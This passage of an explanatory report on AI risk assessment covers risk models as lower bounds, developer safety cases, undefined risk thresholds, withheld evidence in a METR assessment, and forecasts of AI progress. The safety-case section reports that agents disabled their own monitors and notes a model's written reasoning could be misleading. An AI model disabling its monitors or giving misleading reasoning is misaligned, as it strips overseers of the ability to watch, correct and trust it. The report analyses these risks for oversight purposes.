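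They also warn that many risk models may give only a lower bound, because analysts can include only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it can't rule out danger, which requires confidence that the risk is no higher than a certain level. Comparing several risk models may be more useful than relying on one. If their estimates of a risk differ but all show that the same safeguard reduces it most, a developer can choose that safeguard.

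### Making developers argue that a system is safe

The other proposed fix is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a test finds no danger, the developer still has to explain why that result, together with everything else it knows, shows that the system is safe enough.

According to Stelling and colleagues, developers usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks a dangerous ability for cyberattack. It would have to rely on its safeguards and on the model's behaviour, but agents disabled their own monitors in October, which is evidence against both.

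A second argument helps only if it can hold when the first fails. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. But a developer may cite the model's written reasoning as evidence both that the monitors work and that the model has no harmful goals. If that reasoning is misleading, both arguments could fail.

A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, a company can write a persuasive argument whose conclusion is too vague to check. Jackson and colleagues think risk models and safety cases should work together, with the risk model supplying estimates and the safety case explaining why they justify a release. This would make the argument easier to follow, but the estimates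 would be just as uncertain.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, particularly if faster progress is itself a risk, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it.

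### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts can warn developers that a threshold is close before any test does, but recent forecasts of models' test performance have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two did.

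People close to the companies have made similar mistakes. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz says the result didn't surprise him, but people who turn out to be right are more likely to mention their predictions afterwards.

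Forecasts of what models can do in real work may instead have been too high. Naam says that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could do reliably inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so his finding may not apply to every leading developer.

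These two records are compatible, because a model can improve faster than expected on tests and more slowly than expected at work. A developer should probably expect its next model to pass a cyber test sooner than the experts predict. We can't tell from either record how soon someone could use that model to cause severe harm.
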